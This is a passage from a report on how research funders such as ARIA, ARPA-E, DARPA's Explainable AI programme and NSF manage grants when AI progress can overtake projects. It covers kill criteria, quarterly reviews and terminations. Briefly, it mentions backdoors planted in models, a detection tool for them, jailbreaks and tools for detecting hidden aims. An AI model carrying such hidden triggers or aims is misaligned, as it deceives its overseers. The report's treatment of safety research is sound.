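ARIA also dropped the second phase of Technical Area 3, and its programme page confirms that it will not hold the planned call for applications in physical systems such as grids. Existing Phase 1 projects will run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. One Phase 1 team had interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

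ARIA's new focus is cybersecurity. It wants AI to help write software and prove mathematically that the software has the required security properties. HACMS, a US defence research programme, had shown that software with such proofs could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since succeeded Gur as ARIA's chief executive. Proofs for large systems have taken too much human work to be practical, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

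Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. One is AI progress. The other is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI's risks. A funder tracking only technical measures would have missed the declining chance of agreement.

AI progress may overtake the new plan too. Ammann opens the thesis by claiming that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Yet the programme is now spending more on software, the kind of output that AI is most likely to overtake. ARIA can reply that the hard part is the mathematical design, and that better AI makes a proof-checking tool more useful because there is more AI-written code to check. AI companies could also use the tools to train their models, as Dalrymple suggested in the interview. These are good reasons to have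 the toolkit, but they don't settle how much of it people should build by hand in 2026 and 2027. Ammann promises to keep revisiting how far AI has moved the frontier but doesn't specify a result that would end the tooling work.

Cancelling one area also left the others without their main intended user and long-term maintainer. Under the June 2025 schedule, the machine-learning organisation would have approved the requirements for the tools in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of the code in autumn 2027. The second thesis treats maintenance after the programme as an open question.

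ARIA acted on its forecast within days, but applied research in the new direction may start more than a year later. This delay is the weakest part of the agency's record in this case. The second thesis appeared about seven months after the competition ended, and the first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. In November, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the updated programme page, still said the winners would be named "in the coming months". The programme ends in late 2027, so those teams will have about a year.

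The latest funding call gives ARIA more ways to adjust. Teams can apply at any time, ARIA reviews proposals in quarterly batches, and funded teams work in eight-week sprints while a separate group tries to break what they have built. ARIA has told applicants in advance that it may make no awards in a given batch, pause the call or close it early, but applicants cannot tell what would trigger these decisions.

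### What the stop saved and what it cost

ARIA spent at most £1m on Phase 1, about 6% of the £18m commitment it then dropped. Phase 1 gave ARIA the option to stop that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, although ARIA had funded it mainly to compare teams.

Stopping the project would have been much harder and more expensive after the award. At an even rate, the project would have spent £750,000 a month, so if ARIA had changed its mind a year later, £9m would have been gone. ARIA would also have had to close a new organisation whose staff had just left other jobs. The June call required technical milestones and "light touch" quarterly reports. If the chance of AI overtaking the project was 1 in 24 each month and each review cost £100,000, the formula in the previous section gives a review every two and a half months. ARIA's quarterly schedule was close to that, but the reports would have helped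 only if ARIA had used them to reconsider whether the project was still worth doing.

The decision also hurt applicants. Phase 2 had been open for most of its 14 weeks, and the Phase 1 teams had used much of their time. At full size, those teams would have put in between 17.5 and 35 person-months. ARIA funded that work, but any team that entered without a Phase 1 grant worked at its own expense. Some applicants had probably asked donors for conditional promises of £3.6m and prospective staff for letters of commitment, which are harder to ask for a second time. Stopping before the deadline at least spared applicants two months of waiting and interviews for an award that ARIA probably wouldn't have made.

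A published kill criterion would have reduced this loss, and ARIA already had most of what it needed to write one. It could have chosen tests for the four technical objectives, run each new AI model on them and published the results while teams were writing. A criterion based on forecasts would have been better than a threshold on current performance, which would probably not have triggered the stop because Dalrymple acted on what he expected AI to be able to do later. For example, ARIA could have promised to reconsider the award if two successive models beat its published expectations. Applicants could then have decided how much work to risk.

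Public criticism of this decision is hard to find. ETC Group (2026), a campaign organisation, attacks ARIA, but for funding solar geoengineering experiments. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that applicants were content, since people who may want ARIA funding again have good reason not to complain.

It is still unclear whether the £18m will do more good in tooling than in machine learning. Even if ARIA was right to stop the competition, it may have put the money in the wrong place. Finished tools that outside engineers choose to use would be good evidence for the new plan, but the programme has a year left to produce them.

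### Nine-month projects

In the same autumn, ARIA opened a call with a much shorter commitment. The call was for "AI Scientists", systems that form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, interpret the results and start again. It had no particular focus on AI safety, but ARIA faced the same difficulty of funding work on a technology that changes within months.

C2D3's *AI Scientists Funding Call*, a notice from a University of Cambridge data science centre, lists grants of up to £500,000 per team for at most nine months, starting by January 2026. Nine months is about two doublings at METR's recent rate, compared with five or six for the two-year machine-learning project. The call also required teams to already have a working system, so they did not have to spend the first half of the grant building one.

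*Why we're exploring AI Scientists* (Rowstron, 2025) describes a plan to fund five or six teams. Each had to propose one problem it was confident of solving and another it expected to struggle with. The second problem makes the design more robust to AI progress, because if better models arrive during the project and a team's system solves that problem too, ARIA learns that the limit of what these systems can do has moved. In an ordinary grant with a fixed target, the same progress might make the target too easy.

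According to ARIA's *AI in Science*, the call drew 245 applications, more than any previous ARIA call. The agency doubled the budget from £3m to £6m and funded 12 projects, on subjects from cancer vaccines to battery life, but 95% of applicants received nothing. If each unsuccessful proposal took one person a week, those applicants spent about four and a half years of work in total competing for nine-month projects. With short grants, researchers spend more of their time applying, unless the funder keeps the application very short or renews good teams without a new competition.

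Rowstron said in Decoding Science's *On AI Scientists with ARIA's Antony Rowstron and Aayush Chadha* that success would include a realistic map of what these systems can do. ARIA would publish a general synthesis of the findings but not detailed results for each team. This limits what other funders can learn, because a summary may not show which systems failed or why.

Projects that started in January should have finished by about October 2026. The late November updates on ARIA's *AI in Science* included no synthesis, but they did include ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), which describes a benchmark that Rowstron and a colleague built separately from the 12 projects. A map of AI's abilities goes out of date faster than almost any other research result. At METR's recent rate, every four months that ARIA takes to write up the findings makes them about as outdated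 as adding four months to the projects would.

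## ARPA-E's quarterly reviews and early terminations

ARIA stopped its competition before any team had received the £18m. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for energy research, usually decides later whether to stop a project. It reviews every project each quarter and sometimes ends one early. It also opened its internal records to outside researchers, who counted how often it gave projects poor ratings, changed projects and ended them. ARPA-E's projects concern batteries, power grids and biofuels, so the counts aren't direct evidence about AI safety, but they show how a funder behaves when it can decide every three months whether to end a grant.

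### How the programme-manager model works

Congress created ARPA-E in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. It backs energy technologies that companies consider too risky to develop alone. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reports a budget of about $280m a year and about 15 programme directors (ARPA-E's term for programme managers). All of them had research doctorates, and most had worked in industry. The U.S. Code (2019) limits their terms to three years, though the agency can renew them.

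A new director spends up to 18 months choosing a problem and designing a programme around it, usually with a numerical target. A programme on electricity storage, for example, accepted only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The director then recommends which teams to fund and manages the projects. A typical programme might give ten teams $3m each.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) list a flexible organisation and the programme manager's powers over programmes and projects as features of the ARPA model. They suspect that the features depend on one another. For instance, picking risky projects may work badly if nobody manages them afterwards. If so, a grant council that copied only the quarterly reviews might benefit less than it hoped, but nobody has tested this.

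ARPA-E asks outside experts, typically three, to score each proposal, but directors don't have to follow the scores. The National Academies' consultants found that 49% of the funded projects would not have been selected if ARPA-E had funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out.

The two consultants, Goldstein and Kearney, later looked more closely at 165 completed projects in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024). They found that directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, even if another reviewer disliked them. Projects with low scores did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. Of 15 comparisons, 13 showed no clear difference and two favoured the higher-scoring projects. The researchers could not see what the rejected high-scoring proposals would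 have produced, but there is no sign that directors' freedom to choose led to a weaker set of projects, at least in the first few years.

The law also requires ARPA-E's directors to monitor their projects and to recommend restructuring or ending them. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current law, the agency's head sets milestones and can end projects that fail.

### One quarterly review

Before work begins, the team and the director agree on a budget, an end date, and technical milestones, including go/no-go milestones. Each quarter, the team submits a progress report and meets with the director and the director's technical advisers. If the team has missed a milestone, they discuss why and what the team has learned.

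The director rates the project's technical progress, cost, schedule and overall state. In 2015 ARPA-E added a rating for progress towards the market. A green rating means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed significant go/no-go milestones and may not recover.

The same rating can lead to different responses. If a target was too ambitious, the director and the team can lower it, postpone it or drop it. If the team is meeting its targets easily, the director can make later ones harder. The agency can also change the budget or end date, or terminate the project. For example, Smart Wires, a company making devices that steer power between transmission lines, lost the partner that was writing its software. ARPA-E and the company then rewrote every milestone that involved the software, and Smart Wires later tested 99 devices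 on a working grid.

This oversight takes a lot of expert time. Directors told the National Academies that they could each support about 20 projects, which would mean 80 quarterly reviews a year. In one power electronics programme, each project had at least ten contacts a year with the director's team, including site visits and calls.

Researchers differed on whether the reviews were worth the time. In the National Academies report's case studies, Joel Moxley, founder of the drilling company Foro Energy, valued the quarterly check as "a big forcing function". Joanna Aizenberg, who led a Harvard project on slippery coatings, appreciated ARPA-E's flexibility but wanted less paperwork and fewer meetings. Each team approved its own case study before publication, so the complaints may be milder than the researchers' private views.

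### What happened to the ratings

Across all project quarters, directors rated 55% green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The National Academies also published how the overall rating moved from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Most projects kept the same rating from one quarter to the next, and those that changed usually moved one step. A green project had a 1% chance of turning red the next quarter. Together, the table and the overall shares suggest that roughly five out of six new red ratings followed a yellow one, so most teams whose projects turned red had at least three months' warning.

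Directors often used their powers, mostly to adjust projects. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and 17% had such changes in at least 25% of their reviews. The true figures are probably higher, because the database did not reliably record changes to a milestone's target or due date.

ARPA-E extended the 165 projects in Goldstein and Kearney's sample from an average of 2.2 years to 2.7, and added an average of $0.2m to their budgets. Frequent reviews therefore don't necessarily keep projects short. If reviewers consider only whether a team can still reach its target, they can easily justify giving it more time. An extra half a year may matter little in energy research, but at METR's recent rate, the time horizon of AI models doubles about 1.4 times in that period.

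ARPA-E had funded 440 projects by September 2015 and cancelled 25 of them, or 5.7%, according to an appendix to the National Academies' report. The main text describes the 440 as completed projects, but that is almost certainly wrong, because the same chapter counts only 234 projects that had ended by the close of 2015. The 5.7% figure is low partly because many of the other projects were still running. If all 25 cancelled projects are among the 234 that had ended, ARPA-E ended almost 11% of those early.

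ARPA-E probably terminated roughly one in four of the projects that had a red quarter. According to the National Academies, 61% of projects never had one, so 39% did. Those ratings probably come from the 234 ended projects, of which about 91 would have had a red quarter. Dividing the 5.7% termination rate by 39% would give only one in seven, but the two percentages probably have different denominators.

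### Would two red quarters be a good reason to stop?

A funder could replace the director's judgement with a rule to stop any project that gets two red ratings in a row. Directors would then not have to decide personally to end a friend's project. The National Academies considered such a rule but were sceptical, because a lead researcher might be ill or have a family emergency. Their table allows a rough test of the rule.

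Of the red quarters that had a next quarter, 34% were followed by a better rating, usually yellow (29%) rather than green (5%). If a second red rating is no worse a sign than a first, about a third of the projects the rule stops would have improved the next quarter. If the table's odds hold for two quarters, a project that is red today has a 46% chance of being red in six months, a 41% chance of being yellow and a 13% chance of being green.

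The rule would also have ended many more projects than the 25 that ARPA-E chose to end. If two-thirds of the 91 projects had a second red quarter immediately after their first, the rule would have ended about 60. That estimate is probably too high, because some projects finished or lost their funding after one red quarter. If only half had a second, the rule would still have ended about 45. Some projects with consecutive red ratings recovered and ran to their full term.

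The 34% may overstate how often red projects recovered, for two reasons. First, projects that ARPA-E ended while they were red had no next rating, so they are missing from the table. The remaining projects were presumably the ones directors thought could recover. Second, a rating can improve because the director has relaxed a milestone. The consultants found that milestone changes and ratings were correlated, but they could not tell which caused which.

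Waiting also costs money. The average project in Goldstein and Kearney's sample cost $2.38m over 2.7 years, or about $220,000 a quarter. That may be a reasonable price for a one-in-three chance of improvement when most of a project's work is still to come, but it probably isn't near the end.

Automatically ending a project after two red quarters would therefore be too blunt. It would work better to have two red quarters trigger a decision, with the director required to give written reasons for continuing. This would keep the director's discretion while making it harder for a failing project to continue by default.

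Programme directors may let weak projects continue because ending them is unpleasant. Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director from 2021 to 2023, explains in *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the project team may include the director's peers, or people from a past or future employer. She says directors are more willing to risk upsetting them because they can move the money to more promising projects. Staff at a funder that returns unspent money to the treasury don't have this incentive.

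### Did ARPA-E cut the right projects?

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) is the fullest study of these decisions. Goldstein and Kearney found that directors often changed projects, especially their timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or funding was cut were also less likely to produce short-term outputs than uncut projects of similar final size. They conclude that active management can limit the risk of funding bold projects.

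The finding doesn't show that the cuts were right. Suppose ARPA-E shortens one project from three years to two, while another was always meant to last two. The second team planned to have its results ready by then. The first may have scheduled its main experiment for the third year, and some of its staff may have left after hearing about the cut. The shortened project would probably have fewer results even if it was the better of the two.

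Directors also cut projects that were already doing badly, which would probably have produced less even if they had continued. Their lower output shows at most that directors could recognise a struggling project. Judging whether it was right to stop a project requires knowing what it would have produced with the rest of its money and what that money achieved elsewhere. The study has no data on either for the projects that were cut. Short-term outputs are also a poor guide for an agency that hopes for a few very large successes, since one project that succeeds after 15 years could outweigh all the savings from early terminations.

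To settle more of this by experiment, directors could list the projects they were about to end, and the agency could continue a few chosen at random. The National Academies note that control groups are extremely difficult to create in a government programme. Azoulay and colleagues suggest starting with something easier, such as varying how often an agency reviews projects and how long it funds them.

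The National Academies describe only one cancelled project in detail, and it shows how hard it is to judge a cancellation, even afterwards. In 2011 General Electric began an $811,520 project to shrink the magnetic parts in power converters, which are usually the largest components. The team planned to build them from thick films of condensed metal vapour. The plan depended on having a working deposition reactor, but the reactor needed much more work than expected, and the team fell too far behind to catch up. Solving the technical problems would have cost about twice the planned amount.

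General Electric and ARPA-E agreed to end the project after 15 months, three months early. If spending was even, this saved about $135,000. The National Academies thought the project had still brought the technology closer to use and might have benefited from more time. They also noted that the team needed help with materials science, but ARPA-E's advisers knew semiconductors better. Stopping so close to the end saves little money, and a mismatch between the project and its reviewers may have been part of the reason for this stop.

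### The start-ups

Grantees' later results are another way to judge ARPA-E's model. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed young companies that won awards in ARPA-E's first round. It compared 25 ARPA-E start-ups with 1,262 others of the same age, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020). After their awards, the ARPA-E companies patented at twice the rate of the others, even after the researchers allowed for other factors known to affect patenting.

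The business results were less impressive. The companies ARPA-E funded did better than rejected applicants, but they raised no more venture capital than start-ups that had never applied and did no better on survival, acquisitions or stock market listings. They also did not differ clearly from companies with grants from another Department of Energy office.

David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme director, objected that the study had missed $230m of venture capital. It also left out companies that grew from ARPA-E's university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape. Goldstein replied that the study included only companies that existed at the time of the award, to compare like with like. With just 25 companies, one or two big successes could change the result. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed ARPA-E, also doubted the favourable finding on patents, because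 some organisations file several patents where one would do.

The study does not separate the effect of ARPA-E's reviews from the effects of its selection process, money, advice and introductions to investors. Any of these could explain the companies' extra patents, so the study offers little guidance on how often a funder should review. Nearly all the evidence on ARPA-E has the same limit: it gives some support to the model as a whole but doesn't show how much the quarterly reviews contributed. The evidence also comes largely from one set of internal records, covering the years to 2015, and from a small group of researchers who had all taken part in the National Academies' assessment.

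### What the ratings leave out

ARPA-E uses technical milestones to measure a project against its own plan, so a team that meets every target on time and within budget gets a green rating even if the result no longer matters. This weakness is tolerable in energy research because targets stay relevant for years. ARPA-E set its $100 storage target in 2010, and Azoulay and colleagues still called it the industry's usual benchmark in 2018. A target for an AI tool could be obsolete before the second quarterly review.

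A three-year project to find security flaws in code could earn six green ratings in a row before a company released a general-purpose model that did the same job in an afternoon. Most red projects at ARPA-E had three months' warning, but this project's record would have given none, and its rating might stay green even after the release.

ARPA-E itself has had trouble when conditions outside a project changed. It gave about $6.6m to Agrivida, a company engineering crops that would be cheaper to turn into biofuel. As the grant was ending, the programme director found extra money for field trials that potential customers wanted. The trials went ahead, but no significant market for the fuel developed, and Agrivida turned to animal nutrition. Ceres, which was breeding energy grasses, asked for new goals in the final quarter because the market had changed. The director agreed and helped to change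 them, but by then almost four years had passed.

ARPA-E can look beyond a project's laboratory work when it chooses to. The Harvard team with the slippery coating had proposed using it in oil pipelines and water systems. ARPA-E asked the team to begin by comparing ten energy sectors, using small experiments, market research and a list of go/no-go questions. After six months the team chose refrigeration, which wasn't in its proposal. The market rating added in 2015 also draws attention beyond the laboratory, though mainly to customers and investors.

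An AI safety funder could add a quarterly rating for whether it would still fund the project if the application arrived today. To decide, it could test how far the newest AI models get on the project's next milestone. It should keep this rating separate from the progress rating, so that a team that AI has overtaken doesn't look like one that has failed.

The programme-manager model does provide someone who can answer such a question. A director who follows the field every day may notice that a project is becoming pointless before any milestone shows it, as Dalrymple did at ARIA. But this depends heavily on the director. Azoulay and colleagues warn that greater freedom makes an agency more dependent on the talent of its staff, and that directors on short terms may leave before anyone can judge their programmes. ARPA-E's experience with short terms is fairly reassuring. 70% of its completed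 projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that this harmed them.

The model also needs goals that a director can measure. Azoulay and colleagues cite the US government's BRAIN Initiative as a poor fit, because nobody can say what percentage of the human brain is understood. In AI safety, a team can set a milestone for the error rate of a tool that detects hidden aims, but it can hardly set one for a new theory of deception. Goldstein made a similar point in a University of Cambridge announcement of the start-up study, saying there was "no evidence" that the model would work well as a general science fund.

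### Money set aside at the start

When ARPA-E starts a three-year project, it sets aside the full budget from that year's money, so the project's funding is safer than the quarterly reviews might suggest. The agency does this because Congress could cut its budget to zero, and President Trump repeatedly proposed closing it during his first term. DARPA, which is about ten times larger and more certain of its funding, can allocate money year by year.

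ARPA-E reserves the money for a project but can still stop the work and use what remains elsewhere. This avoids much of the conflict between security and flexibility that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe. A team may lose its grant because the work is going badly, but it is unlikely to lose it because the agency has run short of money.

If a funder copied the reviews without the reserve, researchers would have to worry every quarter about their own progress and every year about the funder's budget. Good researchers might accept one of these worries but not both, particularly at a small non-profit with no other source of salaries. ARPA-E's record is not evidence of how such teams would respond, because companies led 18 of the 25 projects it cancelled, and eight of those companies had more than 1,000 employees. General Electric, for example, could lose an $811,520 project with little effect on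 its business.

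## Two programmes with fixed plans: DARPA's Explainable AI and NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

ARPA-E's directors can rewrite a project's milestones every quarter, but many public programmes keep roughly the goal, timetable and teams they began with. Two American AI programmes did so while the technology changed. DARPA planned Explainable AI before anyone published the transformer, the design behind large language models such as those in ChatGPT. NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems three months after ChatGPT came out, but most of the projects in its first round were about vehicles, robots, power grids and other autonomous systems.

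### DARPA's four-year plan

DARPA wanted AI systems that could explain their decisions to the people relying on them. An intelligence analyst, for instance, may need to know why an algorithm flagged a video before deciding whether to report it. The agency's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set out 18 months of technology demonstrations followed by 30 months of comparative tests. XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, dates the original design to 2015.

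| Date | Explainable AI | Elsewhere in AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | DARPA opens the call | AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion in March |
| 1 November 2016 | Proposals are due | |
| May 2017 | Work begins | Google researchers publish the transformer in June |
| Autumn 2018 | Teams run the first formal evaluations | Google releases BERT, an early transformer language model |
| Winter 2019 | Teams present the results | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
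| May 2020 | Second phase under way | OpenAI announces GPT-3 |
| May 2021 | Scheduled end | ChatGPT follows 18 months later |

DARPA's programme manager expected 8 to 12 development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2m a year, according to the slides for the applicants' briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). DARPA chose 11, plus one team to study the psychology of explanation. If each of the 11 cost an amount within that range, together they cost between $35m and $88m over four years.

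DARPA spread its funding across three strategies. Some teams modified deep neural networks to make their inner features easier to describe. Others built models with a more readable structure, such as a chain of causes. The third strategy was model induction, in which researchers treat an AI system as a black box, vary its inputs, and fit a simpler model to its outputs.

DARPA planned only six programme reviews in four years, whereas ARPA-E would have held 16. Teams also sent monthly reports and hosted at least one site visit a year. DARPA used contracts and similar agreements instead of grants, and reserved the right to release money in increments. Under such an arrangement, according to a briefing for contractors (DARPA, 2025), the agency can decide alone whether to release the next increment, but it needs the contractor's consent to add a task. DARPA could therefore stop paying for a project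 more easily than it could redirect one.

The plan left the test problems for the second phase open. In the first phase, the teams would test their systems on problems they chose themselves, while a government evaluator worked with them to define common problems for the second. This gave DARPA a clear opportunity to bring in a language model in late 2018. But the evaluator had to choose problems that suited the teams' existing systems, most of which analysed images and video or controlled simulated agents.

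### What the user studies found

DARPA judged explanations by their effect on people. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 account by Gunning, the programme manager, and Aha, a colleague, describes experiments with up to four conditions each. Participants do a task with the AI system's full explanations, partial ones or none, or with a standard system that can't explain itself. The researchers then measure how well people do the task, whether they can predict the system's behaviour, and whether they know when to distrust it.

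In the July 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, a later programme manager, counts 12,700 participants. About 85% of them worked without supervision, for example through an online crowdworking site. Participants preferred AI systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved participants' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. Some explanations took so much effort to read that they got in the way. Letting users advise the system increased their trust much more than explanations alone did.

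Turek's summary gives no effect sizes, and the only report it cites for these findings covers the first phase. This makes it hard to tell how large the benefits were or how much the second phase added.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was using the right details. This raised its accuracy on bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%, and on aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. A team at Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model to make it fail. A person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020.

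### What still applies to language models

No one seems to have checked systematically which of these results hold for large language models, so the best available way to judge is by what each result depends on.

The findings about users are the most likely to last because they concern human attention and trust. They may matter more now, since a chatbot can produce a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. That explanation may not match how the model reached the answer. If people prefer systems that explain themselves, they may trust such a chatbot too much. DARPA's test of whether users can predict a system's behaviour would help reveal this, but researchers would need to repeat the experiments with chatbots before relying on the old results.

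DARPA's work with users is also fairly unusual in the field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later reported that researchers who propose explainable AI methods often don't test them on people.

Model induction can in principle work on a language model whose owner keeps its inner workings secret, because it needs only inputs and outputs. But a simple model that imitates an image classifier is much easier to build than one that imitates a chatbot. Carnegie Mellon also worked on tracing an AI system's behaviour back to the training data that most influenced it. This can be tried on any trained model, though it takes more computation as models grow. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, and interpretability researchers still try to do this in language models with different tools.

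Much of the rest was tied to the systems it was tested on. Six of the 11 teams worked on autonomous agents, many of them in simulators or in games such as StarCraft II. A display that helps someone follow a game agent's moves is of little use for a chatbot. Using the models with a readable structure would mean giving up most of what a large language model can do. Backdoors remain a danger in language models, but Carnegie Mellon's tool looked for them by altering images.

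### NSF's call for guarantees

NSF knew about ChatGPT when it opened its programme, although it had presumably planned most of the call earlier. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20m over two years for research on AI systems whose safety could be established with high confidence. Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety research, recommended a $5m grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the total. Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, could observe the peer review, but NSF chose the projects.

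Small projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and large ones up to $1.5m over four. NSF expected to fund up to five small projects and four large ones at each deadline, which would cost $10m if all nine received the maximum.

Applicants had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which their definition would hold, and describe how they would show that a system met it. For a self-driving car, the definition might be a maximum chance of collision in specified weather and traffic. This is close to the guarantee Dalrymple wanted at ARIA, but NSF accepted that checking every possible input might be impossible, and also allowed evidence from rigorous tests under realistic but pessimistic conditions. The larger projects also had to run experiments on an actual system.

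NSF excluded research on defending AI systems against adversaries. Read strictly, this ruled out work on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Users were already sharing jailbreaks when the call opened.

| Date | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Elsewhere in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 27 February 2023 | NSF opens the call | GPT-4 follows on 14 March |
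| 26 May 2023 | First deadline | |
| 31 October 2023 | NSF announces 11 projects | |
| 16 January 2024 | Second deadline | |
| September 2024 | | OpenAI releases o1-preview, trained to reason before it answers |
| August 2025 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| Late 2026 | Three-year projects from the first round reach their planned end | |
| Late 2027 | Four-year projects from the first round reach theirs | |

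The last two rows are for projects assumed to have begun around the time of the announcement and run for the longest period NSF allowed. At METR's estimate of the recent rate, AI's time horizon would have doubled about eight times during a three-year project on that timetable.

NSF (2023) announced the first awards 158 days after the deadline, faster than its recent average. The 11 projects shared $10.9m, an average of just under $1m each. Judging by NSF's summaries, only two are clearly about generative AI. Harvard researchers proposed mathematical assurances for tools like ChatGPT, and a team from the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois planned to check programs that generate sequences, such as text. Other projects included a safety supervisor for self-driving cars and home robots, and stress tests for power systems.

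There is no obvious public list of the projects' publications, or of the awards from the second deadline, partly because of NSF's reporting rules. NSF shares information from the teams' annual reports with its two philanthropic partners, but the public summary isn't due until 120 days after a grant expires. For a three-year project that began in late 2023, it would be due in early 2027. Other funders of AI safety have had to plan without this information. NSF could fix this cheaply by publishing a page on each project every year.

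At least one grant from the partnership seems to still be running. GrantEngine, a website that lists funding, shows an NSF award of up to $400,000 that ends on 31 July 2027, for work tested on small self-driving cars. The award acknowledges Open Philanthropy and probably belongs to this programme.

NSF doesn't appear to have held another round. The call described a programme lasting two fiscal years, 2023 and 2024, and NSF has since archived its page.

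### Changing a council grant after award

NSF planned to make these awards as standard grants. The call made each team's proposal part of the award agreement, along with any numbered amendments, so the plan could change later. Under the general rules for US federal grants, a university needs the funder's approval before it changes a project's scope or aims. The researchers would normally request this approval.

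The call has no milestone review at which NSF would compare a project's plan with the latest AI. Teams risked delays to future funding if they failed to submit their annual reports, but the call sets no penalty for faithfully reporting work that had become less useful. NSF can end grants, as it did in 2025, but this is a poor substitute for redirecting them.

Researchers still had some freedom within their original aims. A University of Wisconsin–Madison team, for example, was developing ways to detect data unlike anything in a model's training, and could probably try them on a new kind of model without changing its central question. But a team building a supervisor for self-driving cars would have had to start a different project to study chatbots, and it's far from clear that it should have, since cars still need to be safe.

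NSF already required an annual meeting of the lead researchers. It could have used that meeting to ask each team whether its test system was still the right one, and approved any changes soon afterwards. This would have taken researchers perhaps a few days a year, and NSF would not have needed to threaten anyone's salary. Changing test systems would make a team's new results somewhat harder to compare with its earlier ones, but the team could keep the old system as a baseline for one more round.

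### DARPA's faster route

While Explainable AI was running, DARPA set up a way to fund much shorter projects. In *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), the agency promised that work would begin within three months of announcing a topic. Teams would then have awards of up to $1m and 18 months to find out whether an idea was feasible.

DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) explains how the agency planned to move so fast. DARPA posts a narrow topic and accepts proposals for at least 30 days. Applicants fill in standard templates and can read a model agreement in advance, which leaves less to negotiate. DARPA pays fixed sums when teams complete agreed milestones, so neither side has to account for every expense.

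Each project has a feasibility study of about three to nine months, followed by an optional proof of concept. DARPA can fund the study alone and decide on the proof of concept after seeing the results. If spending on a $1m project is even and the study lasts six months, DARPA will have spent about $333,000 by then. A team with a three-year standard NSF grant faces no such decision.

DARPA's descriptions of the target vary. In *DARPA's 'AI Next' Program Bearing Fruit* (2019), Peter Highnam, then the agency's deputy director, describes allowing 30 days for applications and making an award within 60 days of the deadline, which would be less than a third of NSF's average wait. But slides from DARPA (2018) set a target of less than three months from proposal to award, which would allow about four months between the announcement of a topic and the award.

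The evidence on whether DARPA met either target is poor. Intelligence Community News reported two new topics, posted on 20 August and 15 September 2020, and an award that the software company GrammaTech announced on 7 January 2021. The award may not have been for either topic. If it was, GrammaTech announced it 140 or 114 days after the topic opened. Both periods exceed 90 days, but companies often announce contracts weeks after signing them.

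DARPA has kept using AIE. SamSearch's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024) lists a new year-long announcement that closed in December 2025. The agency presumably finds the scheme useful, but that doesn't show that the awards arrive on time.

If DARPA meets its target, a project ends about 21 months after the topic opens, compared with 57 months from call to scheduled end for Explainable AI. At METR's recent rate, about 5 doublings would occur in the shorter period and 13 in the longer one. A $1m project could test an explanation method on a few hundred people, but building a shared evaluation for 11 teams, as DARPA did over four years, would be difficult on that budget and schedule.

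### Did the fixed plans waste money?

With hindsight, it is easy to argue that both programmes wasted money. DARPA paid teams to explain game-playing agents while other researchers were building the language models that hundreds of millions of people would soon use. NSF then gave most of its first-round awards to projects on AI other than language models. A funder mainly worried about today's chatbots and AI agents would wish that a much larger share of both programmes had studied the predecessors of those systems.

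But that funder would be judging the programmes by a goal they didn't have. DARPA wanted to help analysts and the operators of autonomous vehicles, and NSF asked for methods that would apply beyond any one system. Image classifiers and self-driving cars are still in use. A method for bounding the risk of a robot may also be useful for a robot controlled by a language model, if the method's assumptions still hold.

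Redirecting a programme to match the news can also go wrong, because it may tie the programme to a different system that won't last. In 2018 few people expected language models to become so important, and a manager trying to keep up might well have moved money towards game-playing agents. In his 2016 slides, Gunning illustrated the new age of AI with AlphaGo and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, which were famous at the time but look dated now.

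To measure the waste properly, someone would have to find out how many of the 11 DARPA teams' methods researchers have since used on language models, and whether any NSF team's guarantee still held when the model changed. Without those answers, the arguments that fixed grants protect durable basic research and that they waste money are both plausible but largely untested.

The most useful distinction is probably between a project's question and its test system. Whether an explanation helps someone notice an AI's mistake was a good question in 2017 and still is. StarCraft II was only one system for studying it. A funder could promise four years of money for the question and choose the test system again on a set date each year. DARPA came close to this by leaving the problems for its second phase open, but by then it had already selected teams with particular systems to explain.

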